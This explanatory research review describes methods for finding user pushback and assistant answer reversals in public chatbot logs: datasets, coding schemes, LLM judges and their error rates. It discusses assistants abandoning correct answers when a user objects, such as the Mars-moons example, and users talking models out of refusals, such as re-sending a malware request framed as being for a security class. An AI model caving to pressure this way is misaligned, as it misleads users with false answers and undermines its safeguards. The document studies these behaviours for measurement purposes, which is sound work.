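# Detecting user pushback and answer reversals in public chatbot logs

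## Public chat logs and the four-turn exchange that researchers look for

A chatbot log records what people typed to an AI assistant and how it replied. Several research groups have published millions of these logs, and other researchers use them to study what assistants do when a user disputes an answer. They look for a four-turn exchange. For example, a user asks how many moons Mars has, and the assistant answers two. The user writes "No, that's wrong," and the assistant apologizes and changes its answer to three.

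In the four-turn exchange, u1 is the question, m1 the first answer, u2 the objection and m2 the reply to it, with u for user and m for model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the same letters but numbers the turns from the start of the conversation. For disputes, it is more convenient to start counting at the request that led to the disputed answer, so that u2 is always the objection, even if the user sent other messages earlier.

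If u2 is pushback, meaning roughly that it doubts, disputes or rejects m1, then m1 is a contested answer, and researchers look at whether m2 keeps, hedges or reverses it. In the Mars exchange, m2 reverses a correct answer, since Mars has two moons. If m1 had been "three" and m2 "two", the same objection would have led to a reversal that the user needed. The two transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can only distinguish them by knowing, from outside the conversation, how many moons Mars has.

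Researchers can also write u2 themselves and send it to a model. This lets them control the question and the wording, but it leaves out a real user with their own reason to object. Logs include such users, but researchers can't choose the people or the questions. The companies that run the large chatbots have far bigger logs and often withhold them for competitive reasons, so public work on the subject relies mainly on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

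### The two main collections

The WildChat transcripts come from chat pages on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and demonstrations. Users got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for letting researchers collect and share their conversations. The first release holds one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, with over 2.5 million exchanges (one user message and its reply). *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) describes two entrances that looked the same to visitors, one leading to GPT-3.5 and the other, which opened around October 2023, to GPT-4. Each conversation comes with the model's name, timestamps, a rough location and a hashed IP address, a scrambled code that lets researchers group conversations from one network address without learning the address.

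WildChat has since grown into WildChat-4.8M, named for the size of the full collection. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the open version holds 3.20 million conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones, and two models, gpt-4o and gpt-4.1-mini, account for 90% of it. The removal may affect studies of disputes, since a user who swears at a wrong answer is probably more likely to trip a toxicity filter than one who objects politely. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) reports that the collection runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and covers 76 languages and 1.8 million users. However, the earliest conversation that Hicke and Tomlinson kept after their own filtering in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) dates from 9 March 2023.

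Much of the growth comes from templated prompts rather than ordinary conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson traced huge late spikes in daily traffic to large numbers of prompts built on identical templates for jobs such as translation, so they dropped everything from September 2024 onwards. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* gives an idea of the scale. It first removed duplicates and conversations already present in the first release, which left 1,016,665 in English. It then removed conversations that shared repeated runs of seven words, which left 247,830, about a quarter. A script that submits translation jobs adds an m1 each time, but there is no person to write u2. The rate of pushback per conversation or per answer will therefore fall as scripts add to the data, even if people behave exactly as before.

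*LMSYS-Chat-1M* is older and covers many more models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected its million conversations between April and August 2023 from a free website they ran. Visitors did not need to register, and gave consent by accepting the terms of use. They came from about 210,000 IP addresses and could talk to 25 models through three interfaces: a single-model chat, a "battle" between two anonymous models picked at random, and a side-by-side view of two models the user chose. The two-model interfaces belong to Chatbot Arena, where people compare models and vote for the better answer.

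The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are spread very unevenly across 25 models. The site's default was Vicuna, an open model, and its 13-billion-parameter version was used in 490,712 conversations, compared with 7,304 for GPT-4 and 2,241 for Claude 2. A single reversal rate for the whole dataset would mostly describe Vicuna, a model from 2023, and a separate rate for GPT-4 would be based on very few contested answers.

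The metadata are also less detailed than WildChat's. Zheng and colleagues list a conversation identifier, the model's name, the text, a language tag and the output of OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content. None of these fields identifies the user, the date or the interface. The interface matters because users of the two-model interfaces saw two answers, so "No, that's wrong" might have been a response to the other model's answer or to the disagreement between the two. Liu and colleagues treat the whole set as coming from two-model comparisons, but Zheng and colleagues also include single-model chats, and the listed fields don't distinguish between them.

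### Two further sources

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude made public through share links. Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for addresses matching the format of these links and downloaded the pages, which gave them 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. Of these, 102,740 are from ChatGPT and only 946 are from Claude. The dataset's main attraction is that its conversations come from the commercial products people actually use, often with citations and visible reasoning text preserved.

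Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, merged existing datasets into one format and built a browser extension through which people can donate new chats. The collection contained over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models. It includes WildChat and conversations from Chatbot Arena, so a researcher who pools ShareLM with either of the main collections risks counting the same exchange twice. Donors have 24 hours to delete a chat before it uploads, so they can remove embarrassing arguments with a chatbot before researchers see them.

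### How each source shapes the sample

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that most visitors to their site were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the English part of the data as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models and tend to enter adversarial prompts early. A user may therefore reply "No, that's wrong" to a correct answer just to see whether the model changes its answer. In the log, that u2 looks the same as a sincere objection, and it is close to what a researcher would write in a scripted test.

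WildChat's users came for free access to models that otherwise cost money, and Liu and colleagues judge that their requests are closer to real daily needs. They are still an unusual group. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, grouped by how many days each person used the service. WildChat's mix of tasks and subjects most resembled that of the most active Copilot users. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, and creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Hicke and Tomlinson suspect that the Hugging Face front end attracted experienced people. The subject mix matters because a programmer can run the code in m1 and see it fail within a minute, whereas someone who asked for a poem has few facts to dispute.

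People who share a link have read the conversation and decided that others should see it. This could raise or lower the number of disputes in the data, since a user may share a chat because the assistant was useful or because it gave in to pushback in a funny way. Yan and colleagues argue that using shared chats at least avoids observer bias, in which people behave better when they know they are being watched, as WildChat's users knew they were. The toxicity figures that Yan and colleagues cite suggest that the choice to share has a larger effect than observer bias. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user turns in ShareChat and 6.05% in WildChat, so the users who knew about the logging were ruder, or more of their rude messages stayed in the dataset.

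A user can contest an answer only by writing again, and the median conversation in each of the two main collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, is a single exchange. The table uses the counts that Yan and colleagues compiled. Its last column subtracts one user turn per conversation, which leaves the turns that could be a u2.

| Collection | Conversations | Exchanges | Mean exchanges per conversation | User turns after the first |
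|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2,020,000 | 2.02 | 1,020,000 |
| WildChat-4.8M, open version | 3,199,860 | 5,167,182 | 1.61 | 1,967,322 |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | 660,293 | 4.62 | 517,485 |

ShareChat has less than a twentieth as many conversations as WildChat but more than a quarter as many candidate turns. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the million candidate turns come from at most half of the conversations, so those conversations average at least two each. Several objections may come from one user arguing over one answer, and a researcher who counts them as independent events will overstate the amount of evidence.

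The fourth turn is less of a problem. In the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* found equal numbers of user and assistant turns in each of 777,453 conversations. The release stores complete exchanges, so every u2 in that data has an m2 to label.

### What a log leaves out

First, the logs don't include correct answers, so the researcher has to establish separately whether m1 was right and whether the user had a valid objection. This takes a moment for a question about the moons of Mars, but it may be impossible for one about a user's own code, employer or medical history.

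A log also doesn't record what the user believed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines how users of ShareChat and WildChat respond to answers, and its labels describe visible acts, not private trust. It counts a user as accepting an answer if the user proceeds without a visible check or challenge. Some of those users will have been convinced, and others will have noticed a mistake and decided that it did not matter.

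A user who reads m1, decides it is nonsense and closes the window leaves a one-exchange conversation, just like a user who got what they wanted. Biswas and Lin exclude answers with no user reply, as any study of u2 must. The logs they used also do not show whether a user clicked on a source or looked the matter up elsewhere. A user who did so may come back with the right figure, which then appears as a challenge, or may continue without mentioning it.

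WildChat's hashed IP addresses offer a partial remedy, since a researcher can check whether the same address asks the same question again in a new conversation. But an address doesn't reliably identify a person. One person using a phone and a laptop may appear as two users, and a whole office may appear as one. Hicke and Tomlinson discarded 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks, which removed 677,000 conversations.

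Some users who disbelieve an answer leave without objecting, so counts of written pushback understate how often users disbelieve answers. Others are testing the chatbot and object for fun, which inflates the counts. There is no good way to tell from the transcripts alone which effect is larger.

### Measuring the labels

Researchers can't read millions of follow-up turns by hand, so they use an LLM judge for most of the labelling. The judge is a language model that is given part of a conversation and a set of definitions, and returns a label. Researchers then compare a sample of its labels with human labels, using three measures. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

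Suppose that human readers go through 1,000 user turns and find 100 cases of pushback. A judge flags 80 turns, and 60 of those flags are right. Its precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. It made 20 false alarms and missed 40 cases, so judge and humans agree on 940 of the 1,000 turns. That 94% sounds excellent, but a judge that never flagged anything would reach 90%, simply because pushback is rare in the sample. Kappa corrects for this. With one side marking 10% of turns and the other 8%, chance alone would give agreement of 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.836, and

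kappa = (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.63.

The judge that never flags anything scores exactly 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

Kappa between two humans is equally useful because it shows whether a category is clear enough for anyone to apply. In Liu and colleagues' study, two of the three authors labelled the same conversations. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether a user turn contained feedback at all and 0.60 for choosing among six labels. Two annotators working for Hicke and Tomlinson agreed on whether a conversation had completed the user's task in 62% of cases, a kappa of only 0.25. A judge's score against such unreliable labels would be hard to interpret.

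Recall is the measure most often missing, because it takes the most work to estimate. To estimate precision, a researcher reads only the turns the judge flagged. Biswas and Lin had one person read 200 flagged cases of each kind, and found precision of 0.89 for users checking an answer and 0.92 for users challenging one. To estimate recall, a researcher must also read turns the judge did not flag, and when real cases are rare, finding a few misses means reading many irrelevant turns. Biswas and Lin did not sample those turns, so the number of challenges their classifier missed is unknown.

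## What counts as contesting an answer

Researchers have to decide which user turns count as pushback before they can check a judge's labels. "No, that's wrong" clearly counts, but many other replies are harder to classify. Research groups have defined pushback differently because they wanted the labels for different purposes.

An invented conversation helps test the definitions. A user asks for a lasagne recipe and how long the leftovers will keep in the fridge. The assistant gives a recipe with beef and says the leftovers will keep for three to four days. The question is whether the next user turn, u2, contests that answer.

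### Five ways of sorting user replies

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, wanted to turn users' spontaneous remarks into training data, so they mainly needed to separate satisfied users from dissatisfied ones. They used five categories:

- **Rephrasing:** the user repeats or rewords the request ("How many days can I leave it in the fridge?").
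- **Error pointed out with correction:** the user objects and adds information ("No, it keeps for a week").
- **Error pointed out without correction:** the user only objects ("That's wrong").
- **Request for clarification:** the user asks for something that the answer should have contained ("Does that include the sauce?").
- **Praise:** the user confirms that the answer was good ("Perfect, thanks").

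The first four count as negative feedback, but they are not all disputes. Someone who asks about the sauce may believe the figure of three to four days. Even the category for errors with a correction is mixed, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues' example begins "No, I wanted...". A user who writes that is complaining about a misread request and may not dispute any fact in the answer.

Their prompt for the LLM judge also describes all these turns as responses to errors by the assistant. This is a reasonable shortcut for collecting training data, but a study of reversals needs a label that applies whether or not the assistant was wrong. Otherwise the definition excludes users who wrongly insist that Mars has three moons, and those users might talk an assistant out of a correct answer.

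Biswas and Lin avoid this problem by counting a reply as challenging if it asserts an error or offers a correction or concrete alternative, whether or not the user is right. "No, it keeps for a week" is a challenge even though the user is wrong about how long leftovers keep. A reply is checking if it asks for evidence or confirmation without proposing a different answer, as in "Where did you get that figure?" It is accepting if the user simply carries on, as in "How should I reheat it?"

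A pair of turns qualifies only if the assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user engaged with it. "I hate this poem" would probably not qualify, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues could count it as negative feedback. Biswas and Lin also treat a bare "no" as potentially too ambiguous to label. For example, if the assistant ended its recipe with "Would you like a shopping list?", then "No" just answers that question.

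*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) gives the definition closest to the one needed to measure a reversal rate. It studies WildChat conversations in which the assistant had just challenged or endorsed a position that the user stated as their own. Its codebook (the written definitions that labellers follow) defines pushback as the user doubting, disputing or rejecting what the assistant said, or insisting on their own position. It has separate labels for repair, where the user says the assistant misread the request ("I meant in the freezer, not the fridge"), and for acknowledgement ("OK, good to know").

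This definition depends on what the assistant said rather than on whether the user is happy, so it picks out turns after which the assistant could reverse its answer. It also covers a user who repeats a claim the assistant has just rejected, even if the user never writes "you're wrong". Its main weakness is that Huang collected no human labels under the codebook, so nobody knows how consistently people would apply it. Nobody knows how consistently people would separate checking from challenging either, because only one person reviewed Biswas and Lin's labels.

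*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studies how people and assistants make sure they understand each other, which linguists call grounding. It labels each turn by its role in that process. A user may repair a misunderstanding, reformulate the request, or restart by sending it again in a new conversation. A user may also ask for clarification ("What did you mean by that?"), acknowledge the answer, or follow up by building on it.

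Shaikh and colleagues have no category for disputes. They put both agreeing and disagreeing under "next turn", the label for any expected next move when nobody has misunderstood anything. This makes sense for a study of grounding, since a user who replies "No, it keeps for a week" has understood the answer. But it means that their repair category can't be used to measure pushback. Liu and colleagues map the grounding acts onto the five feedback categories and leave "next turn" and "follow-up" out of feedback, so a researcher who applied that mapping literally would not count plain disagreement.

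*Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) has the broadest scheme, sorting what users ask of an assistant into 57 request types. The scheme is useful for describing what people do with chatbots, but its categories mix disputes with other requests. For example, "System performance feedback" covers both "That answer was wrong" and "Your last response was too formal". "Providing clarification" covers "No, I meant the book, not the movie", which repairs a misunderstanding, and "No, the dinner with my sister was last week", which corrects a mistake about the user's life.

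### How the categories line up

The table applies four of the codebooks to invented replies in the lasagne conversation. Most entries are based on the codebooks' definitions, because the codebooks give few examples. A question mark shows where a definition leaves real doubt. "Other" means that none of Huang's three labels above applies.

| User's reply | Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Biswas and Lin | Huang | Shaikh and colleagues | Pushback? |
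|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's wrong." | Error without correction | Challenging | Pushback | Next turn | Yes |
| "No, it keeps for a week." | Error with correction | Challenging | Pushback | Next turn | Yes |
| "Are you sure?" | Clarification | Checking | Pushback | Clarification? | Yes, but report separately |
| "Where did you get that figure?" | Clarification | Checking | Pushback? | Clarification? | Only if it expresses doubt |
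| "How should I reheat it?" | Clarification or no feedback | Accepting | Other | Follow-up | No |
| "I meant in the freezer." | Rephrasing or error with correction | Unclear | Repair | Repair | No |
| The same question again | Rephrasing | Unclear | Depends on the answer | Reformulation | Only if the assistant opposed the user |
| "Make it vegan." | Clarification or no feedback | Accepting | Other | Follow-up | No |
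| "Perfect, thanks." | Praise | Accepting | Acknowledgement | Acknowledgement | No |

The first two rows of the table are easy to classify, since every scheme with a category for disputes puts them there. The middle rows are harder. Shaikh and colleagues report that much of the early disagreement among their own annotators was over clarification versus follow-up. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an assistant explained how it worked and the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Their automatic method labelled this as a request for clarification, while the human annotator saw a new request. This particular disagreement doesn't affect a reversal rate, since neither reading makes the turn pushback.

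A reply can also do two things at once. Biswas and Lin rank challenging above checking and checking above accepting, so "Thanks, but where did you read that? The packet says a week" counts as a challenge. Liu and colleagues also use a ranking, with corrections first, followed by bare objections, requests for clarification and rephrasing. They needed this ranking for only 5 of 443 turns.

Such a rule finds the dispute but doesn't separate it from other requests in the same message. If the user writes "That's wrong, and make it vegan", the assistant may maintain that the leftovers keep for three to four days and replace the beef with lentils. A labeller who compares all of m1 with all of m2 will see a large change, even though the assistant hasn't changed its answer about the leftovers. The label for u2 should therefore record which claim the user disputed.

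It should also record where that claim appeared. Liu and colleagues assume that feedback concerns the assistant's latest message, but acknowledge that users sometimes go back to an earlier one. A user who has moved on to asking about dessert may write, "Wait, the oven temperature you gave me for the lasagne was wrong." The assistant's latest message is about dessert, so comparing it with the assistant's reply to this objection would not show whether the assistant changed its answer about the lasagne.

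### Objections that leave the facts alone

A user can reject an answer without calling it false. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, wrote challenges for scripted tests and sorted them by their target:

| Target | Example from the scripted tests |
|---|---|
| Truth of the claim | "That's completely false." |
| Evidence | "That's baseless." |
| Competence | "Your reasoning is flawed." |
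| Agreement with established knowledge | "That contradicts standard interpretations." |
| Right to give advice | "You're not qualified to advise on this." |
| Possible harm | "That advice could cause real harm." |

All six are pushback in Huang's sense, because the user doubts or rejects what the assistant said. However, the assistant could accept some of them without changing its answer. If the user writes "You're not qualified to advise on this", the assistant may agree that it isn't a food safety expert and still say three to four days. A labeller who looks only for agreement would wrongly count that reply as a reversal.

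Alnasser and colleagues also vary the strength of each challenge, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", and exclude personal insults. Real users do insult chatbots, so studies of logs have to separate rudeness from disagreement. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) includes a label for impatience and hostility in a scheme for WildChat conversations, but a hostile user may not be disputing anything. "Just give me the recipe, you useless machine" contests no claim, while the polite "Hmm, I'd read that it was a week" does. The scheme also gives each conversation only one label, so it can't identify which answer a user contested.

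### "Are you sure?"

Three codebooks classify this short question differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use it in their prompt as an example of a request for clarification. Biswas and Lin count it as checking, because the user offers no competing answer. Huang counts it as pushback, because the user expresses doubt.

Clarification is the least convincing label for "Are you sure?" It fits awkwardly with Don-Yehiya and colleagues' definition, which is about information missing from the answer, and it groups the question with requests for more detail. The choice between checking and pushback is closer, because the user may disbelieve the answer or may be taking a routine precaution before serving the leftovers to a child, and it's often impossible to tell which from the transcript.

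The question is worth including in a study of reversals because it contains no argument and no alternative figure. If the assistant then drops a correct answer, nothing the user supplied can explain the change. A study limited to Biswas and Lin's challenges would leave out these cases.

Counting "Are you sure?" as a dispute can change the reversal rate substantially. Suppose a sample has 100 explicit disputes, of which 40 lead to reversals, and 50 cases of "Are you sure?", of which 10 do. The reversal rate is 40% for the explicit disputes alone and 33% for both combined. If assistants reversed their answers more often after "Are you sure?" than after explicit disputes, the combined rate would be higher instead. Two studies could therefore report different rates for the same model only because they classified this question differently.

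Huang found that recoding "Are you sure?" didn't change the study's main result. This is only mildly reassuring here, because that result compared how simulated and real users react to being challenged, and a change in the definition could affect both groups equally and cancel out. A reversal rate doesn't compare two groups, so the effect wouldn't cancel out. The simplest solution is to label these questions as pushback and report them on a separate line, so that readers can include or exclude them.

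### Repeated requests and repairs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a repeated question as negative feedback, which is sensible, since satisfied users rarely ask twice. But the user may be dissatisfied because the assistant ignored part of the question or wrote too much, or may just want another version. Shelby and colleagues have a separate category, the regeneration request, for replies such as "Try that again, but in a different style."

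Whether a repeated message is pushback depends on the answer before it. If a user asked for a recipe and its storage time, and the assistant left out the storage time, then asking again "How long does it keep in the fridge?" contests nothing. But if the user wrote "Lasagne keeps for two weeks, so I'll make a double batch", the assistant replied that two weeks was unsafe, and the user then wrote "It keeps for two weeks", the user is insisting on a claim the assistant rejected. A labeller who sees only the user's two messages will call the second a rephrasing, because both contain the same claim.

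Shaikh and colleagues count a restart when the user repairs or reformulates an earlier instruction in a new session within 30 minutes. The assistant may well give a different answer, but it has no access to the earlier exchange, so it can't be giving in to an objection made there. Restarts should therefore not count toward a reversal rate.

Repairs cause a more serious error because the change of answer looks so much like a reversal. If the user writes "I meant in the freezer, not the fridge", a good assistant will change the storage time from three to four days to a couple of months, even though its first answer was right about the fridge. Liu and colleagues classify such turns as rephrasing and include "By house, I mean apartments, not condo" as an example in their prompt. Since rephrasing counts as negative feedback, a reversal rate calculated over all negative feedback would include many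 replies in which the assistant only understood the request better.

The words "I meant" are not enough to decide whether a user is contesting an answer. Huang had language models play the user in real WildChat conversations and compared their replies with those of the real users. Huang measured how much more often users, real or simulated, pushed back when the assistant had challenged their position than when it had endorsed it. This difference was 12 percentage points smaller for the main simulator than for real users. After a challenge, the simulator often wrote something like "I meant...", which the codebook classes as repair.

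A second language model then classified 40 of these supposed repairs for Huang. It labeled 19 as reinterpreting the request and 19 as insisting on it in other words, and at least 12 of the insistent ones as pushback under the codebook's own definition. If 30% of repairs are pushback, the 12-point gap shrinks to 8 points, and if 50% are, it shrinks to 5. If all of them are, the gap reverses to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. So where a study draws the line between repair and pushback can determine its main finding, at least for simulated users, who wrote far more of these turns than real users did.

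### Changed requirements

When a user responds to a lasagne recipe with "Make it vegan", they are giving a new instruction, and the assistant complies by removing the beef, milk and cheese. It hasn't abandoned a position, because it never claimed that lasagne must contain beef. Requests like this are the most likely to distort a reversal rate, because the two recipes look like a complete reversal when compared side by side.

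The codebooks treat such turns inconsistently. Shaikh and colleagues give "Can you make it longer?" as an example of a follow-up, which signals that the user understood the earlier text and wants to build on it. Liu and colleagues exclude follow-ups from feedback, yet they count a very similar request, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", as implicit feedback because it implies that the plot was not fully satisfactory. Shelby and colleagues classify "shorter" as system performance feedback, the same category as "that was wrong". *Beyond Ideal Instruction* has separate labels for goal switching and contradictory constraints, so a change of mind need not be coded as a complaint.

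Counting changed requirements as pushback can inflate the reversal rate. Suppose that users dispute 100 answers and the assistant reverses 30 of them, a rate of 30%. If the labeller also marks 100 changed requirements as pushback, and the assistant follows 95 of them, the sample has 125 apparent reversals out of 200, or 62.5%. The measured rate more than doubles, although the assistant's behaviour in disputes is the same. An assistant that was better at following new instructions would look worse on this measure.

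A labeller has to read u1 as well as u2 to recognize a changed requirement. If the user asked for a vegan recipe in u1 and got beef, "That isn't vegan" contests the answer, because the assistant presented the recipe as meeting the request. Replacing the beef is a justified correction. If the user never mentioned a diet, the same words most likely introduce a new requirement. Separating failures to follow instructions from factual disputes is useful even when both count as pushback, because the user is nearly always the best judge of whether the assistant followed an instruction but is quite often wrong about facts.

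A new requirement can turn into a dispute. A user who asked for a vegan lasagne may then ask for butter in the sauce, which is inconsistent but doesn't contest an answer. If the assistant objects that butter isn't vegan and the user replies "Yes it is", the user is contesting the assistant's objection, and the count should start there rather than at the request for butter.

### Refusals

Users also argue with assistants that decline to help. A user who writes "Why won't you answer? This is a history question" is disputing the assistant's judgement, which fits the definition of pushback. Huang's sample counts refusals as challenges by the assistant, and when an LLM judge marked a challenge as incorrect, it often meant the objection or refusal was unwarranted.

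A refusal may contain a factual claim. If the assistant says it can't read PDF files and the user answers "You read one five minutes ago", the two disagree about something that has a correct answer. There is no such fact to check when the assistant declines to write an insulting poem. It reverses the refusal by writing the poem, and whether that is justified depends on whether it should have refused.

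Attempts to talk a model out of a refusal are harder to label, because users often don't mention the refusal. Shelby and colleagues describe a user who asks for simple malware, then for a script to collect saved banking information, then for a spreadsheet that downloads a remote access tool. The assistant refuses each time. Shelby and colleagues code all three messages as requests to generate functional content, since that is what the user visibly asks for. This is reasonable for a taxonomy of requests, and the messages need not count as pushback either, because each asks for something new. Sending the first request again with "It's for a security class" added would count, because the user would be insisting on what the assistant had just declined.

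Evidence is mixed on how much refusals affect the set of contested answers. In Biswas and Lin's information-seeking conversations, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 2.93 times as high after answers containing a refusal as after other answers, controlling for the model, answer length and position in the conversation. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of the responses they sampled and were about equally common before negative feedback, positive feedback and randomly chosen turns. Both findings may be right, because Liu and colleagues count rephrasing and requests for detail as negative feedback, which could hide a link between refusals and actual disputes.

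Even if refusals are rare overall, they can strongly affect the results from a small sample of contested answers, so a study should report their reversal rate separately. It also shouldn't judge whether reversing a refusal was right by how satisfied the user was afterward. Liu and colleagues noticed that users tended to praise assistants that went along with inappropriate requests, so a grateful reply to m2 may only show that the user got around the refusal.

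## Methods for finding contested answers and their error rates

Researchers have to find pushback among about a million follow-up messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and two million in WildChat-4.8M. Most filter the conversations, sometimes pick out likely candidates by their wording, give what remains to an LLM judge, run a script that rejects malformed output, and read a sample by hand. Later stages don't recover turns dropped earlier, so the losses compound. If a search finds 60% of the objections and the judge recognizes half of those, the study captures 30% of all objections, even though the judge's recall is 50%.

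The main reason for working in stages is to save computing time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, which took about ten seconds per conversation on one graphics processor. At that rate, labeling their 334,319 conversations would take almost 39 days on a single processor.

### Filtering the conversations

Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed every conversation with only one exchange from LMSYS-Chat-1M, leaving 334,319. This filter excludes no reversals, because a reversal requires at least two exchanges.

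Biswas and Lin kept only English conversations, and in WildChat only those from the United States, so their results don't cover most of the world's users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered by language only when they measured their judge's accuracy. They took the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange and removed those that were offensive or not in English, which left 223. They then ran the judge on the whole dataset, including languages in which they hadn't checked its accuracy. Leaving out offensive conversations probably also made the test easier than the real task, because the judge rarely had to distinguish rudeness from disagreement.

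Removing duplicates and templated prompts can discard real disputes. Many people paste the same popular prompt into a chatbot, and one of them may then argue with the answer. A filter that looks for shared runs of words will treat that conversation as if a script had produced it. Researchers can check for this loss by reporting how many conversations with a second user turn each filter removed, and by reading a few of them.

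A judge can also mislabel a long conversation if some of the text is cut. Biswas and Lin gave their judge at most 2,500 characters of earlier context, 5,000 characters of the assistant's answer (roughly 800 English words) and 4,000 characters of the user's reply. If a user disputes the last function in a long program, the judge may receive the objection without the code. Biswas and Lin recorded which texts they had cut and adjusted for this in their statistical models, but the adjustment can't correct a wrong label.

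### Searching for candidates

The simplest search uses a list of phrases such as "that's wrong", "are you sure" and "no, it". It is fast, and anyone can inspect the list. It would find the objection in the Mars exchange, but it would miss "The packet says a week", where the user disputes the storage time for the lasagne without explicitly disagreeing. It would also wrongly flag "What's wrong with my code?" and a pasted short story in which one character tells another "You're wrong."

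Biswas and Lin estimated the accuracy of phrase lists, but for assistants' answers rather than user replies. They made lists for features such as hedges, refusals and disclaimers, read some of the matches, and removed phrases that produced false matches. For example, they dropped "think" as a sign of uncertainty because it often introduces an opinion without expressing doubt. A human reader then checked about 20 matches per list and judged 67% to 85% of them correct, depending on the list. These percentages are rough because the samples were small. For the list at 67%, Biswas and Lin also worked out what would follow if the true figure were anywhere from 43% to 85%.

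A longer list of phrases will nearly always match more turns, so more hits are poor evidence that the list has improved. The extra hits may be objections the shorter list missed, or they may be more false matches from pasted stories. Researchers can only find out by reading them. They also need to read some turns that no phrase matched to learn which objections the longer list still misses.

A text ranker scores every message instead of looking for exact phrases. Huang used one based on TF-IDF, a standard weighting that favours words that are frequent in a message and rare in the collection. Huang searched the assistant's replies for ones that challenged a position the user had stated, and kept the top 0.6%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then decided whether each candidate did challenge the user, without seeing the user's next message. These decisions were not very stable, as 16% of 380 candidates moved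 to "no stance" when Huang repeated the labelling.

Searching the assistant's messages is useful for studying pushback because the user's wording doesn't affect which exchanges are selected. A brief "hm, no" is as likely to enter the sample as a detailed rebuttal. But the search covers only a narrow set of contested answers. It would miss the Mars exchange, because that user had only asked a question before the assistant answered.

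Ranking also favours clear cases. In Huang's main sample, real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges, compared with 8–10% in a random sample of 50 challenges. The difference could be due to chance, because the random sample is small and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 22%. But it is plausible, since users are more likely to argue with an answer that opens with "That is incorrect" than with one that puts a correction in its third paragraph. A rate based on top-ranked answers may therefore be too high for challenges in general.

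### Labelling with an LLM judge

An LLM judge reads the conversation, so it can in principle recognize that "The packet says a week" is an objection. The table lists the main accuracy figures for judges that label user turns. The judges had different detection tasks and were scored against different reference labels, so the figures don't show which judge is best.

| Study | What the judge looked for | Compared with | Precision | Recall |
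|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Any feedback | One author's labels | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Liu and colleagues, whole conversations | Any feedback | Authors' labels | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Biswas and Lin | Checking | One coder's labels | 0.89 | Not measured |
| Biswas and Lin | Challenging | One coder's labels | 0.92 | Not measured |
| Huang | Pushback | Disagreement labels from an outside dataset | about 0.86 | 0.45 |

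Don-Yehiya and colleagues prompted Mixtral to quote each piece of feedback and name its category. It flagged 134 passages, 58 of which matched one of the 101 passages a human had marked. Only 38 also had the right category, for a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.38.

The matching rule partly explains this poor result. A quotation counted as correct only if it lay inside the passage the human had marked and was at least half as long. If the human marked "No, it keeps for a week" and Mixtral quoted "No, it keeps for a week, I checked", this would count as one false alarm and one miss, even though both had found the same objection. Studying reversals only requires finding the right turn, so the judge would probably be more useful for that than 0.43 and 0.58 suggest.

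Mixtral's handling of bare objections is more worrying. The human found 13 of them, but Mixtral never used that category in the test. It may have caught some of them under another label.

Other prompts did worse. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out the categories and asked for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, Mixtral returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human's. When the prompt offered only two categories, Mixtral invented new ones, such as "Asking for Assistance". They also asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5, hoping to discard doubtful cases, but over 96% of the scores were 5.

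In one study, worked examples in the prompt seemed to confuse Mixtral. Yet Liu and colleagues put examples in their prompt for GPT-4o-mini and mostly got better results than with an older prompt. Advice about prompts may not carry over from one model to another, so researchers should test the exact combination of prompt and model they plan to use.

### Snippets and whole conversations

Liu and colleagues compared the two prompts in two settings. In the "sparse" setting, the judge received only a request, an answer and the user's next message, which always contained feedback. In the "dense" setting, it received a whole conversation and labelled every user turn after the first.

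| Setting | Prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Older | 84.2% | 44.9% |
| Sparse | New | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| Dense | Older | 76.0% | 27.0% |
| Dense | New | 61.1% | 35.9% |

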